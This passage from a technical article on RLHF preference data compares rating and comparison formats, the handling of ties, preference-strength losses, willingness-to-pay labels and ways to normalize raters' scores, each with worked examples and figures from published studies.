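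*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM where the same person gave different ratings to the same response to the same prompt. In 57% of these cases, people had no plausible basis in the content for a stable preference. In another 32%, they could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way. For example, someone rated a neutral response to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and 54. If people form such opinions only when asked, the format of the question may well influence the result.

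Two newer human studies used pictures. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both rated and compared paintings. They agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating in 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and quality. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated how well captions fitted images. Their averaged ratings were close to the reference ratings, but individuals used the scale quite differently, and comparisons remove that kind of difference. Higher agreement doesn't prove that comparisons are more accurate, because people can share a bias.

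In the closest replication, Feng and colleagues had 13 AI models both score and compare responses to 650 questions. When the responses came from six models of very different ability, GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed 78% of the time. When a single model had written all the responses, agreement fell to 42%, and none of the other raters did better. These raters are no longer current, but the drop matters for RLHF, where a reward model mostly has to distinguish responses from one model. Part of the drop may be due to noise in the scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that when AI raters scored the same response ten times, at least a fifth of the scores differed from the most common one.

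Human raters also had trouble comparing the similar responses. Feng and colleagues showed each pair to different students in opposite orders, and the students' verdicts conflicted on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones. A hard comparison took 10.4 minutes on average, so collecting more of them would take a lot of raters' time.

Comparing responses can be less accurate than scoring them separately. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), an AI rater judging deliberately misleading examples was 36% accurate when it compared responses and 52% accurate when it scored each one alone. Asking it to reason before comparing raised its accuracy only to 40%. Seeing two responses together may draw attention to superficial differences, such as a more confident tone. Developers who use AI raters should therefore try both formats on examples with known answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are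 Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found that AI preferences depend on how the question is asked, and recommends checking them against human judgments where possible.

### Testing in the same format as training

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the feedback format affects the responses that are finally selected. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it ranked highest. People then compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

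When people compared the responses, random responses from Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time. Responses picked by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the model trained on ratings did better, gaining 5.0 points over random responses, while the one trained on comparisons gained 4.3.

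Bansal and colleagues conclude that each reward model does better when people judge it in the format it was trained on. The human results support this only for comparisons, where the advantage of 5.9 points is fairly large. The difference in the ratings is 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 prompts.

The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller type of reward model, the version trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 gave ratings, and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when GPT-3.5 made comparisons. The pattern persisted when they converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the different losses used originally probably don't explain it.

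GPT-3.5 produced both the training data and the test verdicts, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's biases in one format. This is still a problem for developers, because they often use the same kind of rater for training and testing, and a reward model can look good because it shares the test's bias. Testing in both formats would at least show whether the choice between two reward models depends on the format.

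### Ties and forced choices

A developer can make raters choose a winner or let them call a tie. Raters using the Bansal interface were told to use the tie button "sparingly", but they still called 31% of the pairs equal. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that 30–40% of votes on arena websites are draws.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry model from 1967 that includes ties. With $d$ for the reward difference, the chance that response 1 wins is

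$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(d-\log\theta)$$

and the chance that response 2 wins is $\sigma(-d-\log\theta)$. The remaining probability goes to a tie. The number $\theta$ is at least 1 and determines how readily people call a tie. At 1, nobody does, and at 2, two equally good responses tie a third of the time.

Forcing a choice shrinks the measured gap if people who see no difference flip a coin. Liu and colleagues prove that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model then learns a difference of

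$$d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}$$

The second term always pulls the difference toward zero. Discarding ties pushes it away from zero, because it removes the evidence that many people found the responses equally good. The fitted difference is then the logarithm of the ratio of response 1's wins to response 2's. The table uses $\theta=2$.

| True reward difference | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
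|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ties | 32% | 27% | 15% |
| Learned if raters must choose | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| Learned if the developer discards ties | 0.66 | 1.31 | 2.52 |

Forcing raters to choose makes these gaps about 10% too small, and discarding ties makes them about 30% too large. Changing $\beta$ could correct most of this error if raters called ties equally readily on every prompt. But on prompts where they call ties more often, discarding ties exaggerates the gap more, up to double its true size. Discarding ties also wastes data. Bansal and colleagues dropped the tied pairs when they trained on comparisons, and GPT-3.5 had rated 47% of the pairs equal.

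In a forced choice, undecided raters may not choose at random. If they pick the longer response or the one shown first, the reward model learns that habit as a preference. Allowing ties avoids this but brings back some of the personal differences in scale use that comparisons had removed, since one rater may call a tie unless the difference is obvious, while another nearly always picks a winner.

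The best option is probably to let raters declare ties and to keep those ties in the training data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two models in which a tie is evidence that the reward difference is small. Direct evidence that training on ties improves an AI model is limited. Liu and colleagues found that it worked better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but they had no human data with ties, so they used labels from language models.

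Evidence from arenas seems to contradict this advice. Arena rankings usually count a tie as half a win for each model, as *am-ELO* (2025) describes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that ignoring ties when updating the rankings improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%. Ties were about 35% more likely than usual on very easy or highly objective questions, so a tie often reflects the question rather than the relative strength of the two models.

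An arena ranking, however, is meant to compare chatbots' general capability, while a reward model scores individual responses. If two chatbots both say that Paris is the capital of France, a tie is poor evidence that they are equally capable in general. But the tie is useful for training a reward model, because it shows that these two responses should get similar rewards.

### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

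The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one reward per response can explain every preference, but real preferences may not fit this assumption. Suppose a third of users rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what training does in such cases. It finds the rewards that minimize

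$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{12}\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{12}\,\|\,\sigma(r_1-r_2)\bigr)$$

Here $p_{12}$ is the true share of people who prefer response 1, $w_{12}$ is how often that pair appears in the data, and the divergence measures how far the model's prediction is from $p_{12}$. Training therefore gives the closest possible fit, with more weight on pairs the developer collected more often.

In the circular example, equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs lead to equal rewards. If people's opinions stay the same but the developer collects eight times as many comparisons of X and Y as of each other pair, X gets the highest reward, 0.56 above Y and 0.28 above Z. The model then predicts that 57% of people prefer X to Z, when 67% actually prefer Z.

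More data doesn't solve this. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues learned rewards from up to 131,072 comparisons. When the Bradley-Terry model was correct, the average error in its predicted preferences fell to 2.8 percentage points. When the model was wrong, the error was still 6.6 points, even though the learned rewards were about as close to the best possible fit as in the first case.

The model fits if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of how much more common it is among preferred responses than among rejected ones. A response that makes up 30% of the preferred responses and 10% of the rejected ones gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when somebody creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two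 are then closely linked. But linked responses can still produce preferences that the model fits.

The choice of pairs also affects what a reward model can learn from limited data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models separately on four datasets, using 10,000 comparisons from each, and tested them on general requests. They used another reward model's preferences as the correct answers. A model trained on HH-RLHF, which has many safety comparisons, was 74% accurate. One trained on SHP reached 78% despite smaller reward gaps, apparently because its comparisons covered the relevant differences better. The most accurate model, at 82%, was trained on the same kind of data as the test.

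### Comparing across prompts

Developers normally ask raters to compare responses to the same prompt, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require this. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts as well. Two responses by the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes raters' choices unreliable. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In one of their examples, raters choose correctly 67% of the time, and quadrupling the variance in quality raises this to 78%.

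They tested the idea with six language models and two sets of prompts. Reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons between responses to different prompts picked better responses than those trained on as many comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. It mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

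A reward model supplied all the preferences in these experiments, with some random errors added. It could score any two responses on a common scale, which a person may not be able to do. People asked whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law may choose the topic they like more. The rater's offset still cancels in the algebra, but a difference between the prompt terms, $c_{jx}-c_{jx'}$, remains. A reward model trained on such comparisons may then learn to predict which prompts people like.

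Comparisons across prompts help set a common reward level, which is useful for deciding whether a response is good enough to show but isn't needed for training an AI model. Until somebody tests the method with human raters, collecting more varied responses to the same prompt is a safer way to get clearer comparisons.

### Two responses that divide people

Comparing responses doesn't settle which is better in the earlier case, where most users find response A good, while 35% would give response B a 5 and 20% would give it a 1. Suppose the developer takes one random user's rating of A and another's rating of B, and counts the higher one as the winner. B wins 41% of the time: when it gets a 5 and A doesn't (33.25%), when it gets a 4 and A gets less (7%), and when it gets a 3 and A gets a 2 (0.75%).

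| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| B beats A | 41.0% |
| A beats B | 40.3% |
| Tie | 18.8% |

Without the ties, B wins 50.5% of the time, although A has the higher mean rating, 3.65 to 3.40. The developer would need about 55,000 comparisons to bring the margin of error down to the size of B's lead. The fitted reward difference is only 0.02, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model would favor B by 1.2 to 1. If the mean ratings were used as rewards instead, it would favor A by 12 to 1.

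In a real comparison, one person judges both responses, so the result also depends on whether the people who love B are the ones who like A less. The ratings alone don't show this. The same ratings are consistent with A winning 50% to 35% or B winning 60% to 30%, with the rest tied. Direct comparisons would show which response wins, but they would count a user who finds B slightly better than A the same as one who loves B and can't stand A.

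## Recording how strongly a response is preferred

Comparisons that ignore the strength of preferences can favor the wrong AI model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two AI models that differ on three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and the other has slightly better spelling and style on the remaining two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, even if the developer values the medical correction at 100 and each stylistic improvement at 0.2.

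The Bradley-Terry model usually can't infer the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, because most datasets compare each pair only once. Knowing the strength also makes each comparison more informative. In an example from *ResponseRank*, someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, which implies that B is better than C even though nobody compared them.

The obvious solution is a graded comparison, in which raters also report how much better the preferred response is. This brings back a scale, but ratings are less likely to crowd at the top, because a rater can report a slight difference even between two excellent responses. Raters' tendencies to score high or low still cancel out, but how widely they spread their scores now matters, so some raters will call a difference large that others call slight.

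### The same pairs, rated and compared

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had raters score each response on HelpSteer2's five-point scales, then compare the pair on the −3 to 3 scale also used in HelpSteer3-Preference, where negative numbers favor the first response. They left 0 off the scale to encourage raters to look for small differences. Raters could reject both responses as invalid.

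Written guidelines defined each step. "Much better" applied if, for example, one response was correct and the other wasn't. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste, and raters who saw no difference were supposed to choose the shorter response. Agreement on the raw labels was still only moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three judgments were more than two points apart. The remaining labels cluster at the center, with fewer toward each end:

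| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| First response preferred | 36.5% |
| No overall preference (0) | 22% |
| Second response preferred | 41.6% |

When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons pick up differences that a five-point rating misses. This is plausible, but the figure probably overstates how often that happens. If three raters see no difference and each randomly calls one response slightly better, all three will agree 25% of the time. With five raters, at least three always agree, so averaging the three most similar judgments would always produce a preference. The rule about shorter responses could also make raters agree on pairs they considered equal.

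The labels correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, so the two formats matched far better than in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where some people rated responses and others compared them. Here the same raters did both in one sitting, which made it easy for them to stay consistent.

### Margins and weights

Developers have mostly used strength labels by modifying the Bradley-Terry loss. Write $\Delta$ for the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and $m$ for the strength, from 1 to 3. The margin loss subtracts the strength from the difference, and the scaled loss multiplies the whole loss by it:

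$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Suppose a rater finds one response much better ($m=3$), but the reward model scores it only 1 point higher than the other. The plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss is the largest because the gap of 1 is well short of the margin of 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair in the training data three times.

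The two losses also behave differently as the gap grows. The pull toward a larger gap is $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ for the margin loss and $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the scaled loss. With $m=3$, these are similar at a gap of 1 (0.88 and 0.81), but at a gap of 3 the pull is still 0.50 for the margin loss and only 0.14 for the scaled loss. This helps explain why the margin loss pushed rewards toward two extreme groups in *Llama 2* (2023), which introduced it for reward models. The paper also found that the margin loss improved accuracy on pairs that differed clearly.

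When people disagree, the choice of loss can decide which response gets the higher reward. Suppose 60 people find the first response slightly better and 40 find the second much better. The plain loss puts the first response ahead by 0.41. The margin loss puts it ahead by 0.40, so the strength of the 40 people's preference hardly affects the result. The scaled loss puts the second response ahead by 0.69, because each of the 40 has a weight of 3 and each of the 60 has a weight of 1.

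Nobody has shown that "much better" is worth exactly three times "slightly better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses weights of 10, 3 and 1, following an earlier reward model. With those weights, the second response would lead by 1.90. The paper calls the weights margins but multiplies the loss by them, so its "Bradley-Terry with a margin" is a scaled loss.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with each loss, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested the models on the original RewardBench.

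| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

They conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if training uses the strength of preference, and that combining them works best. As a check, they replaced the comparisons in the second stage with ones derived from the ratings. The score was 92.9, no better than regression alone, which suggests that the real comparisons contained information the ratings did not.

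These gaps are small. With 2,985 test prompts, a score of 93% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, although comparing models on the same prompts is somewhat more precise. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions per run, and reported whichever scored highest on RewardBench. After they removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, the combined model scored 93.3. Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When they kept the pairs with strong disagreement and used every judgment, the score fell to 92.3.

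Using the strength of preferences made no measurable difference when training AI models directly on the comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, models trained with direct preference optimization scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with scaling. Models trained on comparisons derived from ratings scored only 47.7, so collecting real comparisons seems to have helped more than using their strength.

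Researchers have since moved to harder tests and newer data, especially RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer3-Preference. Meta dropped the margin from its next reward model because the margin helped less as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert writes that most developers still keep only the direction of each preference, not its strength.

Newer results for fixed margins are also weak. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained AI models on HelpSteer3's strength labels. They used a reward model to compare these models' responses to 800 prompts with those of plain direct preference optimization. Fixed margins won 50.6% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model and 54.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

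For the larger model, dividing each response's implicit reward by its length raised the win rate to 56.6%, and adding a learned scale for each prompt raised it to 65.3%. This scale controls how strictly the loss enforces the margin on a given prompt, which should help where preferences are noisy. Most of the gain therefore came from these two changes rather than from the margin. The experiments used one random seed, and estimating the scale requires training five extra models.

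### Learning the size of each step

Khorasani and colleagues point out that a margin loss doesn't represent the probability of a label. If two responses have equal rewards and the margin is 1, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of being preferred, so the probabilities add up to 54% instead of 100%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces margins with an ordinal model, like the one for single ratings but applied to the difference between two rewards. Write $d$ for the reward of the second response minus that of the first. The thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ mark where a difference becomes slight, clear and large. For the labels 1 to 3, the probability is

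$$P(k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_k-d),\qquad \zeta_4=\infty$$

The label 0 covers the range from $-\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_1$, and the negative labels mirror the positive ones. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and a reward difference of 1, the probabilities are:

| Label | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.8% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 11.9% |

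The loss is again the negative logarithm of the label's probability. For a label of 3, it is 2.13, exactly the same as the margin loss with a margin of 3. At the ends of the scale, the ordinal model is therefore a margin loss with a learned margin.

The ordinal loss differs from the margin loss for the labels in between. With the margin loss, a larger gap always fits "slightly better" at least as well as a smaller one. With the ordinal loss, the best gap for that label lies midway between the first two thresholds, at 1 in this example, and a gap of 5 gives a loss of 4.0. If every rater slightly prefers a response without a typo, the fitted gap therefore settles at 1 instead of growing without limit. Strong minority opinions also count, so in the example of 60 and 40 people, these thresholds put the second response ahead by about 0.5.

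The developer needs a penalty to stop the thresholds from growing during training. If the model already places every training pair in the right category, doubling all rewards and thresholds lowers the loss. The paper proves this, and in practice the thresholds kept growing without a penalty. The penalty therefore partly determines the overall size of the rewards, and the developer can correct that size with $\beta$.

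The researchers tested the method with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two benchmarks. They compared it with margins, scaling and soft labels, which train the reward model toward a fixed probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. Averaging the published scores over the six combinations of language model and dataset gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
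|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, mirrored thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The ordinal model beat margins in nine of twelve cases, tied in one and lost in two. But at least one of the three simpler methods beat it in five of the twelve cases, and each result comes from a single training run.

Another experiment suggests how much such results can vary by chance. The researchers shifted between 25% and 100% of the training labels up or down by one step. RewardBench scores ranged from 80.8 to 84.6 with no clear trend, compared with 84.3 for the original labels, and the highest score came from shifting every label. The researchers interpret this as robustness to noise. It also means these benchmarks hardly show whether a reward model has learned preference strength correctly.

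Predicting the strength labels themselves is a more direct test. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordinal model was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one step 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to finished reward models gave at best 16.1% exactly right, 48.7% within one step and 78.1% within two. Always guessing 0 would probably do better than these fitted thresholds, since the distribution of the full dataset implies it would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time. The ordinal model clearly beats that guess, but it is still far from precise.

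The paper also reports that when the ordinal model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, its two rewards differed by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry. Smaller errors do less damage in training. But the penalty generally keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, so a fair comparison would require putting both models' rewards on the same scale first.

### Ranking preferences by strength

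An ordinal model with one set of thresholds still assumes that "much better" means the same to every rater. *ResponseRank* avoids this assumption by comparing strengths only within one rater's judgments. If a rater calls one preference clear and another slight, the first pair should have the larger gap in reward. A rater who stretches or compresses the scale changes the size of both gaps but not their order, so the training signal stays the same.

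The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowd workers judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Using the stated strength improved the score on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points over plain Bradley-Terry, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement among the four workers as the measure of strength improved it by 3.0 points. Response time was not useful, perhaps because the workers were also answering other questions.

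Agreement among annotators probably helped because it identifies reliable labels. But it is a poor measure of how much a difference matters, since everyone may prefer one response only because the other has a typo. It also requires several judgments of each pair, whereas asking an annotator how strongly they prefer a response requires only one.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters which of two preferences is stronger. Training then requires the stronger preference to have at least as large a reward gap as the weaker one. This method has no strength scale, so ratings can't crowd at the ends of one, and the developer doesn't have to choose any margins. But a rater has to consider four responses to answer each question, which would be tiring with long responses.

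### What an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum ask for the strength of a preference in money, as the most a person would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. This amount is called willingness to pay. Ratios between amounts of money are meaningful, unlike ratios between steps on a scale, so an improvement worth $5 should justify giving up four improvements worth $1 each.

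They support the approach with a theorem. No training method that uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can pick the best AI model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 on the second. One possible developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they produce identical comparisons. Any method based on these comparisons must therefore pick the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

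The theorem concerns the preferences of a single person, whom Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer. The two developers in the proof are alternative possibilities for that person, not people whose opinions must be combined. The theorem is also a worst-case result. If one available model is best on every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it. The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so asking which of two improvements matters more, as in the preference-over-preferences method, could supply the missing information without numerical scores.

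Trade-offs between prompts seem to occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 prompts while training a model with direct preference optimization, and 27% of them ended with a higher loss than they started with. This shows that training improved the fit on some prompts at the expense of others, although a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse response.

They hired five people, who gave more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The raters reported informally that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. If $w$ is the amount for moving from response $y$ to the better response $y'$, the reward model minimizes

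$$\bigl(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\bigr)^2$$

This loss penalizes gaps that are too large or too small. A second theorem shows that the method finds the best model if the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and response.

Squared error also gives extreme amounts a lot of influence, so mistakes in the data can do a lot of damage. Whitfill and Slocum show a randomly chosen example of a high amount, 6.34, next to a low one of 0.13. The rejected response in the high example is "#NAME?", an error that spreadsheets display when they misread a cell as a formula. The large amount may therefore reflect a damaged file rather than anything an AI model wrote.

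To test whether the amounts contain useful information, they trained one model on the amounts and another on plain preferences, then had both predict amounts for new pairs. The first model's mean squared error was 56% lower, which makes its typical error about a third smaller. The amounts are therefore not just noise, but some advantage was to be expected because only the first model had trained on exactly what the test measured.

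The most direct test of the problem described by the theorem used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Raters compared the responses, stated an amount for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for plain preferences. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The result may be somewhat inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising. Raters may also have chosen the model they preferred overall by adding up the three amounts they had just stated.

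In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact preference strengths for a large dataset. Training on them raised the average reward by 50% more than training on plain preferences. Accurate strengths could therefore be valuable, but the strengths people report are much noisier.

With the real amounts, the gains were mixed:

| Measure | Plain preferences | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
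| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, stylistic differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts seems to have made the model less sensitive to style and more sensitive to substance, as intended. But both methods ranked new pairs only slightly better than chance. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. Training on amounts ranked 65% of pairs correctly at $\beta = 0.01$ but only 34% at $\beta = 0.25$. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the two methods differed by about ten wins, which could be chance.

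### Objections to using money

No money changes hands in this method, so raters can name any amount without paying it. Whitfill and Slocum reply that experiments with real and hypothetical payments usually give similar results. Overstating does no harm if raters do it by the same factor everywhere, since doubling every amount doesn't change which model is best.

Uneven exaggeration would be harmful. Suppose a rater would really pay $2 for a safer answer and $3 for a clearer one, but triples the first amount because safety sounds important. Training on the stated amounts of $6 and $3 would then favor safety over clarity, although the rater values the clearer answer more. Paid raters also judge other people's prompts, so they must imagine what the answer would be worth to someone who needed it. A better test would give actual users a small budget and sometimes charge them the stated price for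 the better response. Whitfill and Slocum suggest fixed budgets as future work.

The next objection is that people value money differently. A wealthy rater may offer $10 for an improvement and a poorer one $1, even though both care about it equally. This doesn't affect comparisons within one person's judgments, provided that a dollar is worth about the same to that person throughout, as the second theorem assumes. But when a developer pools several raters' amounts, the wealthy rater has ten times as much influence as the poorer one.

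Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this with a proof that multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number doesn't change which model that person prefers. The proof is correct, but it covers only one person, and using different multipliers for different people can change the result for the group.

For example, Ann would pay $2 to get the first response instead of the second, and Ben would pay $4 to get the second instead of the first. The raw amounts favor the second response by $2. If Ann's amounts have a standard deviation of $1 and Ben's have a standard deviation of $4, dividing each amount by that person's standard deviation gives 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so the adjusted amounts favor the first response.

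Dividing by the spread removes an unfair advantage if Ben's amounts vary more simply because he is richer, but it removes real information if he cares more about the quality of responses or happened to judge pairs with larger differences. The adjustment assumes that everyone cares equally on average, but how much each person cares is part of what the amounts were supposed to measure.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that the adjusted amounts, pooled across raters, form a smooth distribution with one peak. But this is weak evidence that the adjustment worked, because the adjustment forces every rater's amounts to have the same spread. In the training data, each pair has an amount from only one rater, so Ben's larger spread could come from the pairs he judged. Having all raters price the same pairs would at least show whether it does.

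## Combining raters who use scales differently or truly disagree

When two people score the same response differently, they may share an opinion but use the scale differently, or they may want different things from a response. Only differences in scale use are errors, and a developer should remove them before training. When raters really disagree, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each opinion. Any formula that turns many ratings into one reward sets these weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately.

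### Centering each rater's scores

The simplest correction for scale use is to subtract each rater's own average. Standardizing also divides by the rater's standard deviation:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-\bar s_j}{d_j}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s score for response $i$, and $\bar s_j$ and $d_j$ are the average and standard deviation of that rater's scores. Subtracting $\bar s_j$ removes the rater's offset and dividing by $d_j$ removes the rater's stretch, if all raters judge sets of responses that are equally good on average and equally varied.

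That condition can easily fail. Suppose Mia scores a strong AI model's responses to three prompts, and Tom scores a weak model's responses to the same prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's scores (strong model) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Tom's scores (weak model) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mia's scores, centered | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tom's scores, centered | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If Mia and Tom use the scale in the same way, the strong model's responses are two points better on every prompt, and centering erases the difference. But if Mia scores one point too high and Tom one point too low, the responses are equally good and centering gives the right answer. Both cases produce the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is true.

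As with willingness to pay, dividing by the standard deviation can mislead, because it exaggerates trivial differences when a rater happens to get nearly equal responses.

Assigning responses at random prevents systematic errors like the one in the table, but each rater still needs enough ratings. Write $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance of the offsets and $\sigma^2$ for the rest of the variance in scores. For a rater with $n$ ratings, centering removes an error with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and adds one of about $\sigma^2/n$, because the rater's average also depends on which responses the rater happened to get. Centering therefore helps only if

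$$n>\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

In PRISM-X, differences between raters made up about 23% of the remaining variance, so centering would start to help at about four ratings per person. If the share were 5%, centering would need about 20 ratings per person to help. With few ratings, subtracting only part of the gap between the rater's average and the overall average is safer. The best fraction to subtract is $n/(n+\sigma^2/\sigma_b^2)$, where $n$ is the rater's number of ratings, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between raters, and $\sigma^2$ is the rest of the remaining variance. For a PRISM-X rater with four ratings, this is about half.

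Normalizing scores can go wrong in conference reviewing, where each reviewer scores only a few papers. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

### Estimating severity and quality together

A Rasch model estimates how severe each rater is and how good each response is at the same time, so a rater doesn't look severe just for getting weak responses. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply such a model to ratings of hate speech, where raters answer ten questions about each social media comment. The model describes the choice between two neighboring answers, $k-1$ and $k$:

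$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta_i-\delta_q-\alpha_j-\tau_k$$

In their case, $\theta_i$ is how hateful comment $i$ is, $\delta_q$ is how extreme a comment must be before people agree with question $q$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$. For chatbot responses, $\theta_i$ would be quality, and $\delta_q$ would drop out if raters answered only one question.

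Suppose a response has a quality of 1 and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. A rater choosing between these two scores gives the 4 about 62% of the time if their severity is 0, and about 38% of the time if it is 1. Once the developer has estimated both raters' severities, the harsher rater's 3 no longer counts as evidence of a worse response.

This works only if raters overlap. The equation contains the difference $\theta_i-\alpha_j$, so lowering the quality of all of Mia's responses by 2 and her severity by 2 changes none of the predictions for her scores. If nobody else scored those responses, we can't distinguish a strong AI model from a generous rater, and the method does no better than centering. A response that both Mia and Tom score can show where the gap in the table comes from. If both give it a 3, the gap is real, and if Mia gives it a 4 and Tom a 2, the gap comes from how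 they use the scale. Even if they share no responses, a third rater who shares some with each of them links their scores, although errors add up along such a chain.

One shared response isn't much evidence, since a single rating is noisy. The hate speech data contain ratings of 50,070 comments by 11,143 people. The original measurement scale was built on 70 of these comments, which have more than 200 annotations each. A developer could likewise give every rater the same ten responses. If a single rating is typically off by about one point, ten shared responses estimate each person's offset with a standard error of about 0.3 points.

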